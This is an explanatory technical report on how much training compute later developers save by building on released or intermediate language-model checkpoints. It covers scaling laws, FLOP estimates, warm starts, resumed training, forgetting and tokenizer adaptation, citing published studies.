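# How much training compute released weak or intermediate checkpoints save later developers

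## What a checkpoint is and how a compute saving is measured

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network behaves. Developers of large language models save checkpoints throughout a training run, and some publish one or more of them. An intermediate checkpoint is one saved before the end of the run. Anyone who downloads a published checkpoint can use the model as it is, continue training it, enlarge it, adapt it to a new subject or train another model on its outputs. All of these routes start from something better than random numbers, so a later developer may need less training compute, meaning fewer arithmetic operations, because of the compute already used in the original run.

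The size of that saving matters for decisions about publishing weights. A weak or half-trained model will usually look harmless if judged only by what it can do by itself, but it might still save a later developer much of the compute needed to train a much stronger model. Whether it does has to be measured, and studies that reach very different answers often differ mainly in what they count.

### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

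A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short strings that are often words or parts of words. Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer starts from random weights and runs a very large body of text through the model. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and an optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The standard measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.13 means that the correct token typically received a probability of about 12%, and a loss of 2.33 means about 10%.

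Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text competently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) took models of one and four billion parameters through the whole sequence. They pretrained on up to 320 billion tokens of web text, continued pretraining on up to 50 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, fine-tuned on worked answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to correct answers. Most studies of reuse start from a base model and count only pretraining compute.

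The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers vary it on a planned schedule, raising it during a short warm-up and lowering it towards the end of the run, which reduces the loss further. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that the final loss was best when the length of the schedule matched the number of tokens in the run. A checkpoint taken partway through a longer schedule has a higher loss than a run planned to end at that point would have reached, so it tends to look worse than its training compute would suggest.

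A newer schedule, warmup-stable-decay, keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. In *InfiX-V1*, a report on a large model grown in stages, InfiX AI (2026) used this schedule to get many results from one run by branching off at different points and finishing each branch with a decay phase lasting 10% of the steps.

### Counting the arithmetic

The usual estimate of training compute goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Passing one token forward through a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

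FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The estimate omits a term that is small in large models and grows with the length of text the model reads at once.

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In one of its examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5e22 FLOP (7.5 × 10^22). When the token count is secret, the annex allows compute to be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. In another of the Commission's examples, a model with only 600 million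 parameters took about 1.3e23 FLOP, some 1.7 times as much as the 3.8-billion-parameter one, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

The formula fits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, called experts, so N must count only the active parameters. The model in *InfiX-V1* has 209 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active for any one token. Using the total for N would overstate the compute about fifteenfold.

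### The scaling law

Loss falls with more parameters and more tokens in a regular enough way that researchers can fit a curve to it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the extra loss from limited model size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited training. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the runs.

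A developer with a fixed budget must choose between a bigger model (more parameters, N) and more training tokens (D), since 6ND cannot exceed the budget. The split is best when shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. If the exponents α and β are equal, the optimal ratio D/N is (B/A)^(1/α), whatever the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives this derivation and notes that with exponents near 0.35, the ratio is 20 when B is about 2.85 times A. Twenty tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb often called the Chinchilla rule, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it. Under this rule, compute is 120 × N², so a model twice as large needs four times the compute.

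The original constants had a flaw. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and found that the reported fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the other two methods in the same paper and the Chinchilla model itself. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made matters worse. Their refit is

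L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it brings the ratio back to about 20. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 205 billion tokens (1.23e22 FLOP), it predicts a loss of 2.13: a floor of 1.82, plus 0.16 for limited size and 0.15 for limited training.

Developers now deliberately depart a long way from the rule. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) explains that running a model for its users typically costs far more than pretraining it, so developers spend extra training compute on a small model that is cheap to run, a practice called overtraining. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, received about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Many published models are therefore small but took a lot of compute to train, and are well past the point where more tokens improve them quickly.

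### Compute saved and the share recovered

Sunk compute is the compute the original developer spent on a checkpoint before anyone else built on it. Additional compute is what a later developer spends after starting from that checkpoint. From-scratch compute is what the later developer would need to reach the same quality from random weights. The compute saved is the from-scratch compute minus the additional compute. Dividing the compute saved by the sunk compute gives the share of sunk compute recovered.

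Suppose a release took 1e24 FLOP to train, which at 20 tokens per parameter would make it a dense model of roughly 90 billion parameters. A later developer wants a model twice the size, trained on twice the tokens, which would take 4e24 FLOP from scratch. Starting from the release, the developer reaches the same loss with 3.2e24 FLOP of additional compute. The saving is 0.8e24 FLOP, which is 80% of the compute used to train the release and 20% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. Because the same saving can be reported as either percentage, a claim about savings needs to state its denominator. The 80% measures how well the checkpoint transfers, and the 20% measures how much the release matters to someone building the larger model.

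Earlier work has measured a head start by the from-scratch training it replaces. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned pretrained models on a new kind of text and estimated how much of that text a randomly initialized model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. They called the result the effective data transferred, which is measured in tokens with model size held fixed. A compute measure has to allow the later developer any model size, because the from-scratch route that uses the least compute may involve a different one.

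Later developers are generally unlikely to save all the compute used to train a checkpoint, and one reason has experimental support. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments in two stages. They pretrained a base model, then either enlarged it or moved it to new data and continued training. Base models pretrained on more tokens started the second stage with lower loss, but each further token reduced the loss by less.

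### Why the saving has a ceiling

A release can save at most the compute needed to reproduce the checkpoint, because a developer without the release could reproduce the checkpoint and then continue exactly as someone with it would. The minimum compute for training from scratch is therefore at most the compute needed to reproduce the checkpoint plus the additional compute used to continue from it. The saving is that minimum minus the additional compute.

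A checkpoint can save a later developer at most the compute they would need to reproduce it, which may be well below what the original developer used. Better recipes lower this limit over time. Overtraining lowers it too, at least for someone who wants a large model. Training Llama 3 8B on 1,900 tokens per parameter took about 7.3e23 FLOP. The refitted scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues predicts a loss of about 2.02 for that model. By the same law, a model of about 34 billion parameters would reach that loss on roughly 650 billion tokens, using 1.3e23 FLOP. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the 500 billion tokens behind the law, so only the rough ratio deserves any trust. But if the 34-billion-parameter model is at least as good a starting point, the 8B model can save its user no more than about a fifth of the compute used to train it.

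The argument's weak step is its assumption that the later developer can reproduce the checkpoint. The original developer may have trained on licensed or private text, or on web pages that have since disappeared. A from-scratch run without that data might need much more compute to reach the same quality, or might never reach it. The later developer may also lack know-how. The estimate 6ND covers the final run but leaves out the experiments that settled the data mixture, the learning rates and the fixes for unstable training. A developer without the recipe has to run such experiments, and downloading the weights avoids some of them. In these cases the share of sunk compute recovered can exceed 1. The excess reflects access to data and skill more than access to compute, and it should be largest for developers far behind the frontier, who have the least data and skill.

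### Equal additional compute and equal total compute

Studies of checkpoint reuse rarely report the compute saving directly. Most compare the loss curve of a run that starts from a checkpoint (a warm start) with that of a run that starts from random weights. The estimated saving depends heavily on whether the warm-started curve includes the compute already used to train the checkpoint.

A comparison at equal additional compute leaves out the compute used to train the checkpoint. Both runs get the same new budget, and the run with the lower loss is better. In the worked example, each developer uses 3.2e24 FLOP and only the warm-started run reaches the target, so the release looks valuable. A comparison at equal total compute also counts the compute used to train the base model. The warm-started run then takes 1e24 + 3.2e24 = 4.2e24 FLOP, 5% more than the 4e24 FLOP needed from scratch.

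A warm start beats training from scratch at equal additional compute whenever the share recovered is above zero, but at equal total compute only when the share is above one. Equal additional compute is therefore a very weak test. If the base model has half the target's parameters and both are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, training the base takes a quarter as much compute as training the target, so leaving it out gives the warm-started run an unstated 25% larger compute budget.

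Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, estimated the advantage of a warm start with and without the base model's compute. They enlarged small language models and continued training them. For each compute budget, they estimated the largest growth factor (the enlarged model's parameter count divided by the original's) at which the warm start still matched training from scratch. Their main analysis leaves out the base model's compute because a developer who downloads a checkpoint often has no way of knowing it. For a target of 287 million parameters, the limit fell from about 12.4 at the smallest budget to 4.6 at the largest. With the base compute included, it fell from 8.3 at the smallest budget to 1, meaning no advantage, at the two largest. The estimates come from parabolas fitted to a handful of points, and with base compute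 included the limit drops from 4.0 to 1 between two neighbouring budgets, so the exact budget at which the advantage ends is uncertain. Including the base compute lowered the limit at every budget, so the direction of the shift is not in much doubt.

A warm start's apparent saving can exceed the ceiling set by the checkpoint's sunk compute when the from-scratch baseline is inefficient. *InfiX-V1* counts the compute used before its models were enlarged and still finds that they reach the same loss with about 20% less compute than models trained at full size throughout. Suppose the full-size run uses 1 unit of compute and the grown run uses 0.8, including 0.3 before the growth. A developer who starts from the released small model needs only 0.5 units of additional compute, so the apparent saving is also 0.5, more than the 0.3 already used. But a developer without the release could also start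 small and grow the model, using 0.8 in total. Against that baseline, the release saves 0.3, exactly its sunk compute, and the other 0.2 comes from the better training method.

A later developer who receives the weights free can either build on them or train from scratch. Comparing these options at equal additional compute shows whether the release helps at all. Measuring how much it helps requires estimating the compute needed to reach the same quality from scratch, and quality is hard to convert into compute.

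### Why quality is a poor guide to compute

Scaling laws imply that even a mediocre model can take a lot of compute to train. In recent models, loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.06, an exponent fitted in *InfiX-V1*. Halving the compute therefore raises the loss by only about 4%, since 2^0.06 is 1.04, and cutting it to a tenth raises the loss by about 15%. Six years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of −0.05 on different data and much smaller models, which gives increases of 3.5% and 12%.

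Scaling laws with an explicit loss floor are even flatter over this range. In the 10-billion-parameter example, halving the tokens raises the predicted loss by 2%, from 2.13 to 2.17, and cutting them to a tenth raises it by 9%, to 2.33. Subtracting the floor first would make these percentages larger, but nobody knows the floor precisely. The original fit to the Chinchilla data gives a floor of 1.69 and the corrected fit gives 1.82, a gap almost three times the increase in loss from halving the tokens.

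If loss scales with compute to the power of −0.06, a 1% lower loss corresponds to about 18% more compute. Small errors in measuring quality therefore cause large errors in estimating compute, and a model that trails another by a few percent may have used half as much compute or nearly the same amount.

Benchmark scores have the same weakness, along with some of their own. Qi and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tests rose from about 46% at 20 billion pretraining tokens to 52% at 80 billion. Doubling the tokens to 160 billion added less than a percentage point, so the scores hardly distinguish the last two models, though one took twice as much compute to pretrain. Their one-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens also performed on a par with TinyLlama-1B, an earlier open model trained on 2 trillion.

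Equal compute can also produce unequal quality. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an older model with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60.0%. A weak score can therefore mean that a model was trained with little compute or that its compute was used inefficiently. The difference matters to a later developer because the ceiling on the saving depends on how much compute it would take to reproduce the model's usefulness now, and most of the inefficiently used compute would not be needed again.

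### Turning a quality gain into compute

Any study that reports a better loss or score from a released model still has to express the gain in FLOP before anyone can speak of a saving. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, worked out a method for a neighbouring problem, the value of techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a search engine. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain, and it takes four steps:

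1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the improved performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Both C and C′ must refer to efficient training, or the ratio will also reflect wasted compute.

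The same steps apply to a warm start, with the released checkpoint in place of the technique. In the worked example, the later developer uses 3.2e24 of additional compute to get a model that would have taken 4e24 from scratch, a gain of 1.25. The compute saved is the additional compute multiplied by the gain minus one, or 3.2e24 × (1.25 − 1) = 0.8e24, as before. If a study reports only that a warm start ended with a 1% lower loss at equal additional compute, the −0.06 exponent implies a gain of roughly 1.18.

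Step three is the difficult one because it needs a series of comparison models that usually do not exist. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and often settled for a lower bound. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times the training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the pretraining compute.

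A gain on one benchmark can fail to carry over to others. On question answering, the same calculation for Toolformer uses a comparison model with only about 7 times its compute. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned to follow human instructions, shows a gain above 3,900 on instruction following but none on many standard language tests, so it is not equivalent overall to a model trained with 3,900 times its compute. Large measured gains are usually limited to a particular skill, and they may barely reduce the additional compute a developer would need to improve a model at everything.

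Studies of released checkpoints can make the same error. A model that a later developer has adapted to mathematics may beat a general model trained with much more compute on mathematics. Converting its mathematics score into compute will then show an enormous saving from the release, but that saving disappears on any other subject. Loss on broad text covers everything the model has to predict, so a saving measured with it is harder to inflate than one measured with a benchmark.

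## Resuming the training of an unfinished model

The most direct way to use someone else's checkpoint is to continue training the same model on similar data. If the continuation matched the run the original developer would have done, it would save a developer who wants that particular model all the compute already spent on the checkpoint. Real continuations save less, mainly because the later developer usually gets the weights without the rest of the training state, and because the checkpoint may come from a point in the learning-rate schedule that makes further training awkward.

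### What an exact resumption needs

Developers train most large language models with the Adam optimiser or its variant AdamW. For every parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter) and the squared gradient, and uses both to size the next update. These averages, called the optimiser state, contain twice as many numbers as the weights. Resuming training exactly requires the weights, the optimiser state, the position in the shuffled training data, the current learning rate and the rest of its schedule.

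Resuming training even requires the same software. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini et al., 2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, compares two implementations of a small stabilising term in the loss. Both gave the same loss value, but their gradients differed slightly and the training curves drifted apart. The team saw no harm to the loss or benchmark scores, but still abandoned the branch that used the second implementation and retrained from the point of divergence.

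A developer who has only the weights must restart Adam's averages from zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this zero starting value as the reason for raising the learning rate gradually at the start of any run, and this warm-up also works for a resumed run. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) reset the optimiser before continuing because people who download open weights may not have its state. They tried warm-ups lasting 0%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the new run. With no warm-up the loss spiked at first, but after 50 billion tokens all four runs performed about equally well. Losing the optimiser state therefore seems to do very little harm.

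Matching training conditions exactly matters more to researchers than to developers, who can usually accept an approximation if they just want a good model. For example, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tests how long traces of particular documents survive in a model by putting two versions of OLMo 2 through its official post-training recipe with identical data, order, settings and seeds.

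### Checkpoints from the constant phase

The learning rate at the checkpoint matters more than the optimiser state. Many developers have used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along half a cosine curve from its peak to about a tenth of that value, over a training length they fix in advance. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) points out that extending such a run changes the intended schedule, and that any intermediate checkpoint has already been through part of the decay.

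The warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids this because the main run can stay at a constant learning rate. Whenever the LLM-jp-4 developers needed a finished model, they forked the run and decayed the learning rate only in the copy. A later developer who gets a checkpoint from the constant phase can do the same and choose any total training budget.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain why this works by comparing the loss landscape to a river valley. At a high learning rate, the weights move quickly downstream but also bounce between the steep hillsides, which keeps the loss high and hides the progress. Once the learning rate drops, the weights settle towards the river and the loss falls sharply.

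A checkpoint from the constant phase therefore looks worse than it is. In an experiment in *IMU-1* (2026), a report on small language models, a run that stayed in the constant phase ended with a training loss of 3.188, and one that spent its last 20% of steps decaying reached 3.125, the same as a cosine run. That is a 2% difference. With the exponent of −0.06 from *InfiX-V1*, someone inferring compute from loss would conclude that the undecayed model had used about 28% less than it had. (A 10% decay ended at 3.234, worse than no decay at all, so these single readings are probably noisy.)

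Finishing a model can take little additional compute. Walsh and colleagues stopped the main training of their 7-billion-parameter model after about 3.9 trillion tokens, before its cosine learning-rate schedule had ended. They then decayed the learning rate to zero over 50 billion tokens of better data, did this three times with different data orders, and averaged the three sets of weights. The average score on their development benchmarks rose from 53.0 to 62.9, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 24.1 to 67.5. The extra 150 billion tokens added less than 4% to the compute. Much of the gain, especially in mathematics, must come from the new data, but anyone who had evaluated the model before this stage would have badly underestimated how well it could perform after a little more training.

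### Re-warming a finished model

Developers more often publish finished models, after the learning rate has decayed. Training further at that low rate is slow, so the later developer has to raise it again, which researchers call re-warming.

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, started from the 410-million-parameter model in Pythia, a public series from the research group EleutherAI. The model had already trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed English dataset. They re-warmed the learning rate and continued training on SlimPajama, a newer dataset built from similar sources. All the re-warmed models ended with lower loss on SlimPajama than a fresh model trained only on SlimPajama. A model that continued at a constant learning rate did best for the first 100 billion tokens, but the fresh model had overtaken it by 200 billion.

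Re-warming also damaged the model. To check whether the change of data was the cause, Gupta and colleagues re-warmed the model on 50 billion more tokens of the Pile itself. The loss still rose and did not recover, so at least part of the damage comes from the learning rate.

Wen and colleagues measured how the first developer's learning-rate schedule affects resumed training. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 50 billion tokens, decayed the learning rate, and continued for another 50 billion. When both halves used the cosine schedule, the final loss was 0.04 higher than when both halves used a constant phase followed by a short decay. They traced the difference to the first half by swapping the schedules in the second half. Models that began with the constant phase consistently continued better, even after decay. Wen and colleagues suspect that training for a long time at a small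 learning rate does hidden harm. For models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the loss of their resumed constant-phase runs stayed within 0.006 of that of separate cosine runs tuned for each total budget.

The refitted scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues can be used to convert these gaps in loss into compute. At a fixed model size, only its data term changes. Under this law, a fresh run of about 92 billion tokens would end with a loss 0.006 higher than a run of 100 billion. A developer who took over a checkpoint at 50 billion tokens, trained it for 50 billion more and ended with that gap would therefore have saved 42 billion tokens, or 84% of the compute already used to train the checkpoint. With a gap of 0.04, the equivalent fresh run is only about 60 billion tokens long, and the saving drops to roughly 20%. The law was fitted to different data, so the contrast between the two cases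 is more reliable than either figure.

Ibrahim and colleagues got a better result from cosine-trained checkpoints by raising the learning rate again, decaying it a second time, and mixing in some of the old data (replay). They continued training models of 405 million and 9.6 billion parameters from 300 billion tokens of the Pile to 300 billion of SlimPajama. The resulting models matched models of the same size trained from scratch on both datasets. Taken literally, an exact match means that the share recovered is 1. The smaller model is weak evidence for this because its 600 billion tokens come to about 1,500 per parameter, where even a large difference in tokens barely changes the loss. The larger model, at about 60 tokens per parameter, is a stronger test.

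A developer who plans for reuse can avoid the problems of re-warming. Wen and colleagues note that, with ordinary warmup-stable-decay, the developer would have to publish the last constant-phase checkpoint as well as the final model for others to continue the run. Their simplified version resumes from the decayed checkpoint at the high constant learning rate, and it slightly outperformed resuming from the earlier checkpoint at equal total compute. If that holds at larger scales, withholding the unfinished checkpoint would do almost nothing to hinder later developers once the final weights are public. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* already calls warmup-stable-decay the emerging standard for pretraining, so finished models should become easier to resume.

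### Loss of plasticity

Warm-starting, or continuing to train an already trained network, can make it perform worse on unseen data than a network trained from scratch. This problem is closely related to loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new things after earlier training. The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained a ResNet-18 network on half of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, until it converged, and then on the whole set. They compared it with a fresh network trained only on the whole set. Both fitted the training images perfectly, but the warm-started network classified 74.4% of unseen images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the fresh one. On CIFAR-100, which has more categories, the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%. Some settings of batch size and learning rate closed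 the gap, but with those settings the warm-started network took about as long to train as a fresh one.

Their remedy, shrink-and-perturb, changes every weight before training resumes:

θ_new = λ × θ_old + p, with p drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)

Here λ lies between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 1 with no noise gives an ordinary warm start, and setting it to 0 gives a fresh start. Ash and Adams fed the network 1,000 new images at a time. With λ at 0.6 and a little noise, the network matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch after each addition and trained much faster.

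Shrinking a network's weights and adding noise before resuming training works, according to *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020), because it evens out the gradients. A warm-started network already fits its old images, so new images produce much larger gradients and dominate the updates. Shrinking the weights mostly preserves the network's top answer for each image but lowers its confidence, which raises the loss on the old images. In practice the noise is a scaled-down random network, so *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) writes the method as λθ + γθ_init, a blend of the old weights θ and a fresh initialisation θ_init.

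The problem does not seem to carry over to large language models in this form. The image networks made hundreds of passes over a small dataset until they had fitted it completely, whereas a language model sees most of its text once and never comes close to fitting it. Gupta and colleagues looked for loss of plasticity by re-warming three checkpoints of the same Pythia model from different points in training. The latest checkpoint did best on both old and new data, and the earlier ones learned no faster. The success of Ibrahim and colleagues at 9.6 billion parameters also suggests that the problem does not carry over. A developer who continues training a language model at the same size therefore has little reason to shrink its weights. Some methods for enlarging models still do so. Mallik and colleagues multiply the inherited weights by 0.4 before adding new ones.

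### When a less-trained checkpoint is the better start

In one setting, more pretraining has made a checkpoint worse to build on. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the training of OLMo-1B, an earlier Allen Institute model, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens was better than the one with 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions, which put it level with a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens. The last 23% of the pretraining compute therefore made the model worse for this use.

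Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, the models with more pretraining got worse by a larger amount. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and past some point the extra damage outweighs the quality gained from more pretraining. They acknowledge that the OLMo checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in amount of pretraining. To remove this confound, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters separately for each token budget, decayed the learning rate to zero in every run, and still found the effect.

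In the later paper *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute much of the problem to the learning-rate decay itself. They estimated the sharpness of published checkpoints, meaning how strongly small changes to the weights alter the model's predictions. In SmolLM3 and Apertus, two models trained with warmup-stable-decay, sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and jumped when the decay began. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The evidence is correlational, as they say, and most of their models have between 1 and 3 billion parameters. They also found that fine-tuning at a lower learning rate preserves more of the base model's ability, so developers can avoid some of the loss.

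Watts, Li and colleagues tested the implication in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). For a 60-million-parameter model, decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but a 5% decay gave the best balance after fine-tuning. They also took OLMo-2-1B, which had been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with an optimiser that favours flatter regions of the loss. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it forgot 31% less than a version given the standard final stage. This optimiser roughly doubles the compute per token, so the extra training took about 2.5% of the original compute.

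These results seem to conflict with the finding of Gupta and colleagues that the latest checkpoint was the best starting point, but the two uses are very different. Gupta and colleagues continued training for 240 billion tokens at a high learning rate, long enough to reshape the model, while fine-tuning is short and mainly has to avoid damaging what the model has already learned. The harm from overtraining also appeared only at an extreme ratio of tokens to parameters. It appeared in OLMo-1B at 3 trillion tokens, roughly 3,000 per parameter, but Springer and colleagues saw no such effect in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens, about 430 per parameter. A large model trained near the compute-optimal ratio is unlikely to suffer from it.

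### Public series of intermediate checkpoints

A few developers publish checkpoints from throughout a training run. The Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, come with checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses some taken after only 1, 2 and 4 steps. LLM360, another open project, offers two 7-billion-parameter models, Amber and Crystal. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares them because Amber's data leans towards ordinary language and Crystal's towards code.

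OLMo 2 is the most complete series of checkpoints. Walsh and colleagues released the weights, training data, code, recipes, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints for models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model start after 1 billion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). The 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6.6 trillion tokens, using about 1.3e24 FLOP. Because the data and code are also public, a later developer could continue a run almost exactly as the original went. OLMo 3 adds checkpoints from three successive stages of training.

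Researchers mostly use these series of checkpoints to study how abilities emerge during training. The published runs that resume training are small. Gupta and colleagues used about 6e20 FLOP to continue Pythia, and Watts and colleagues used about the same for their 50-billion-token run, including the extra compute their optimiser needed. Ibrahim and colleagues used about 1.7e22 FLOP to continue a 9.6-billion-parameter model, but they started from a checkpoint they had trained themselves. Companies have resumed training at industrial scale internally. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how the Chinese developer DeepSeek took a checkpoint of its own DeepSeek-V2 from before the learning rate had decayed and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens to improve its coding.

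Outside developers have had little reason to resume training from a public intermediate checkpoint, because the finished model from the same series is usually available too and is normally a better starting point for general further training.

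## Training a released model further on new data

Many developers who start from a released model want it to be good at something the original does badly, such as Portuguese, mathematics or repairing software. They can continue its pretraining on relevant text. The training method is the same, but changing the data can reduce the compute saved, because only part of what the model learned helps with the new text, and training on that text can damage the model's existing abilities.

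### Forgetting and replay

Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. In 2024 a group continued pretraining English models on Chinese text and measured their loss on both languages throughout. When a model with 1.4 billion parameters continued training on Chinese alone, its English loss rose from 2.40 to 3.68, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct English token fell from about 9% to 2.5%. Smaller models forgot more of their English.

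Replaying some of the old kind of text largely prevents this. The group tried mixtures with 1% to 80% English. For the same amount of compute spent on Chinese text, the Chinese loss ended up the same whatever the ratio, and around 30% English was enough to leave the English loss lower than at the start. Replay therefore adds only the compute for the extra tokens, so a mixture with 20% English needs 25% more compute to cover the same amount of Chinese. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *CMR Scaling Law* that developers can predict the mixture ratio that preserves general ability while building a specialised one, rather than searching for it blindly.

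A high learning rate adapts the model faster but also erases more of what it learned before. In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) trained a model further on data that were mostly the same as before. They got the best results by starting at the low rate where pretraining had ended, a tenth of the peak rate, and decaying from there. Every warm-up they tried lowered accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues instead raised the rate again because they were training for as long as the original run, on a different dataset.

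### Changing the tokenizer

A tokenizer built mainly for English splits text in other languages into many short pieces, which raises the compute needed per word. Developers can replace the tokenizer, but the model then needs new embeddings, the vectors that represent each token.

Dobler and de Melo (2024), in *Language Adaptation on a Tight Academic Compute Budget*, replaced the tokenizer of Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, with a German one. The model's loss per German word started at 5.84, compared with 2.56 with the original tokenizer, but the two were level after a tenth of the training run. The new tokenizer did not clearly improve German benchmark scores. For Arabic, the original Mistral-7B took more than five times as long to evaluate as a model with an Arabic tokenizer.

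Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, adapted Qwen3, Alibaba's series of open models, to Portuguese. They replaced its vocabulary of 151,000 tokens with one of 49,000 and computed the new embeddings, without any training, from those of tokens that both vocabularies share. This lowered the four-billion-parameter model's score on ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, from 77.6 to 36.0. Training on 50 billion tokens of Portuguese brought it back to 77.5.

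### Pretraining as extra data

Hernandez and colleagues found a simple formula for the effective data transferred, D_T, their measure of what a head start is worth. They pretrained transformers on 24 billion characters of English and then fine-tuned them on Python code until they stopped improving, so D_T counts the extra Python that the head start replaces:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters, leaving out embeddings. For English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. Because α is so small, fine-tuning on a hundred times more Python raises D_T, the amount of Python that pretraining is worth, only about 2.3 times. That amount is large, but it matters less as the developer's own supply of Python grows.

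For a model with one billion parameters, the formula becomes D_T ≈ 50 million × D_F^0.18 and gives these values:

| Python characters used for fine-tuning | Effective data transferred | Python needed from scratch | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.60 billion | 0.60 billion | 99.8% |
| 100 million | 1.4 billion | 1.5 billion | 93% |
| 10 billion | 3.2 billion | 13.2 billion | 24% |

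At a fixed model size and number of passes over the data, compute is proportional to data, so the last column is also the share of from-scratch compute saved. The release replaces nearly all of a small project's training but only a quarter of a large one's. The share of sunk compute recovered rises with project size, from 2.5% in the first row to 13% in the last, if the original developer made one pass over the 24 billion characters of English. These figures count only the model's use for Python, not for English.

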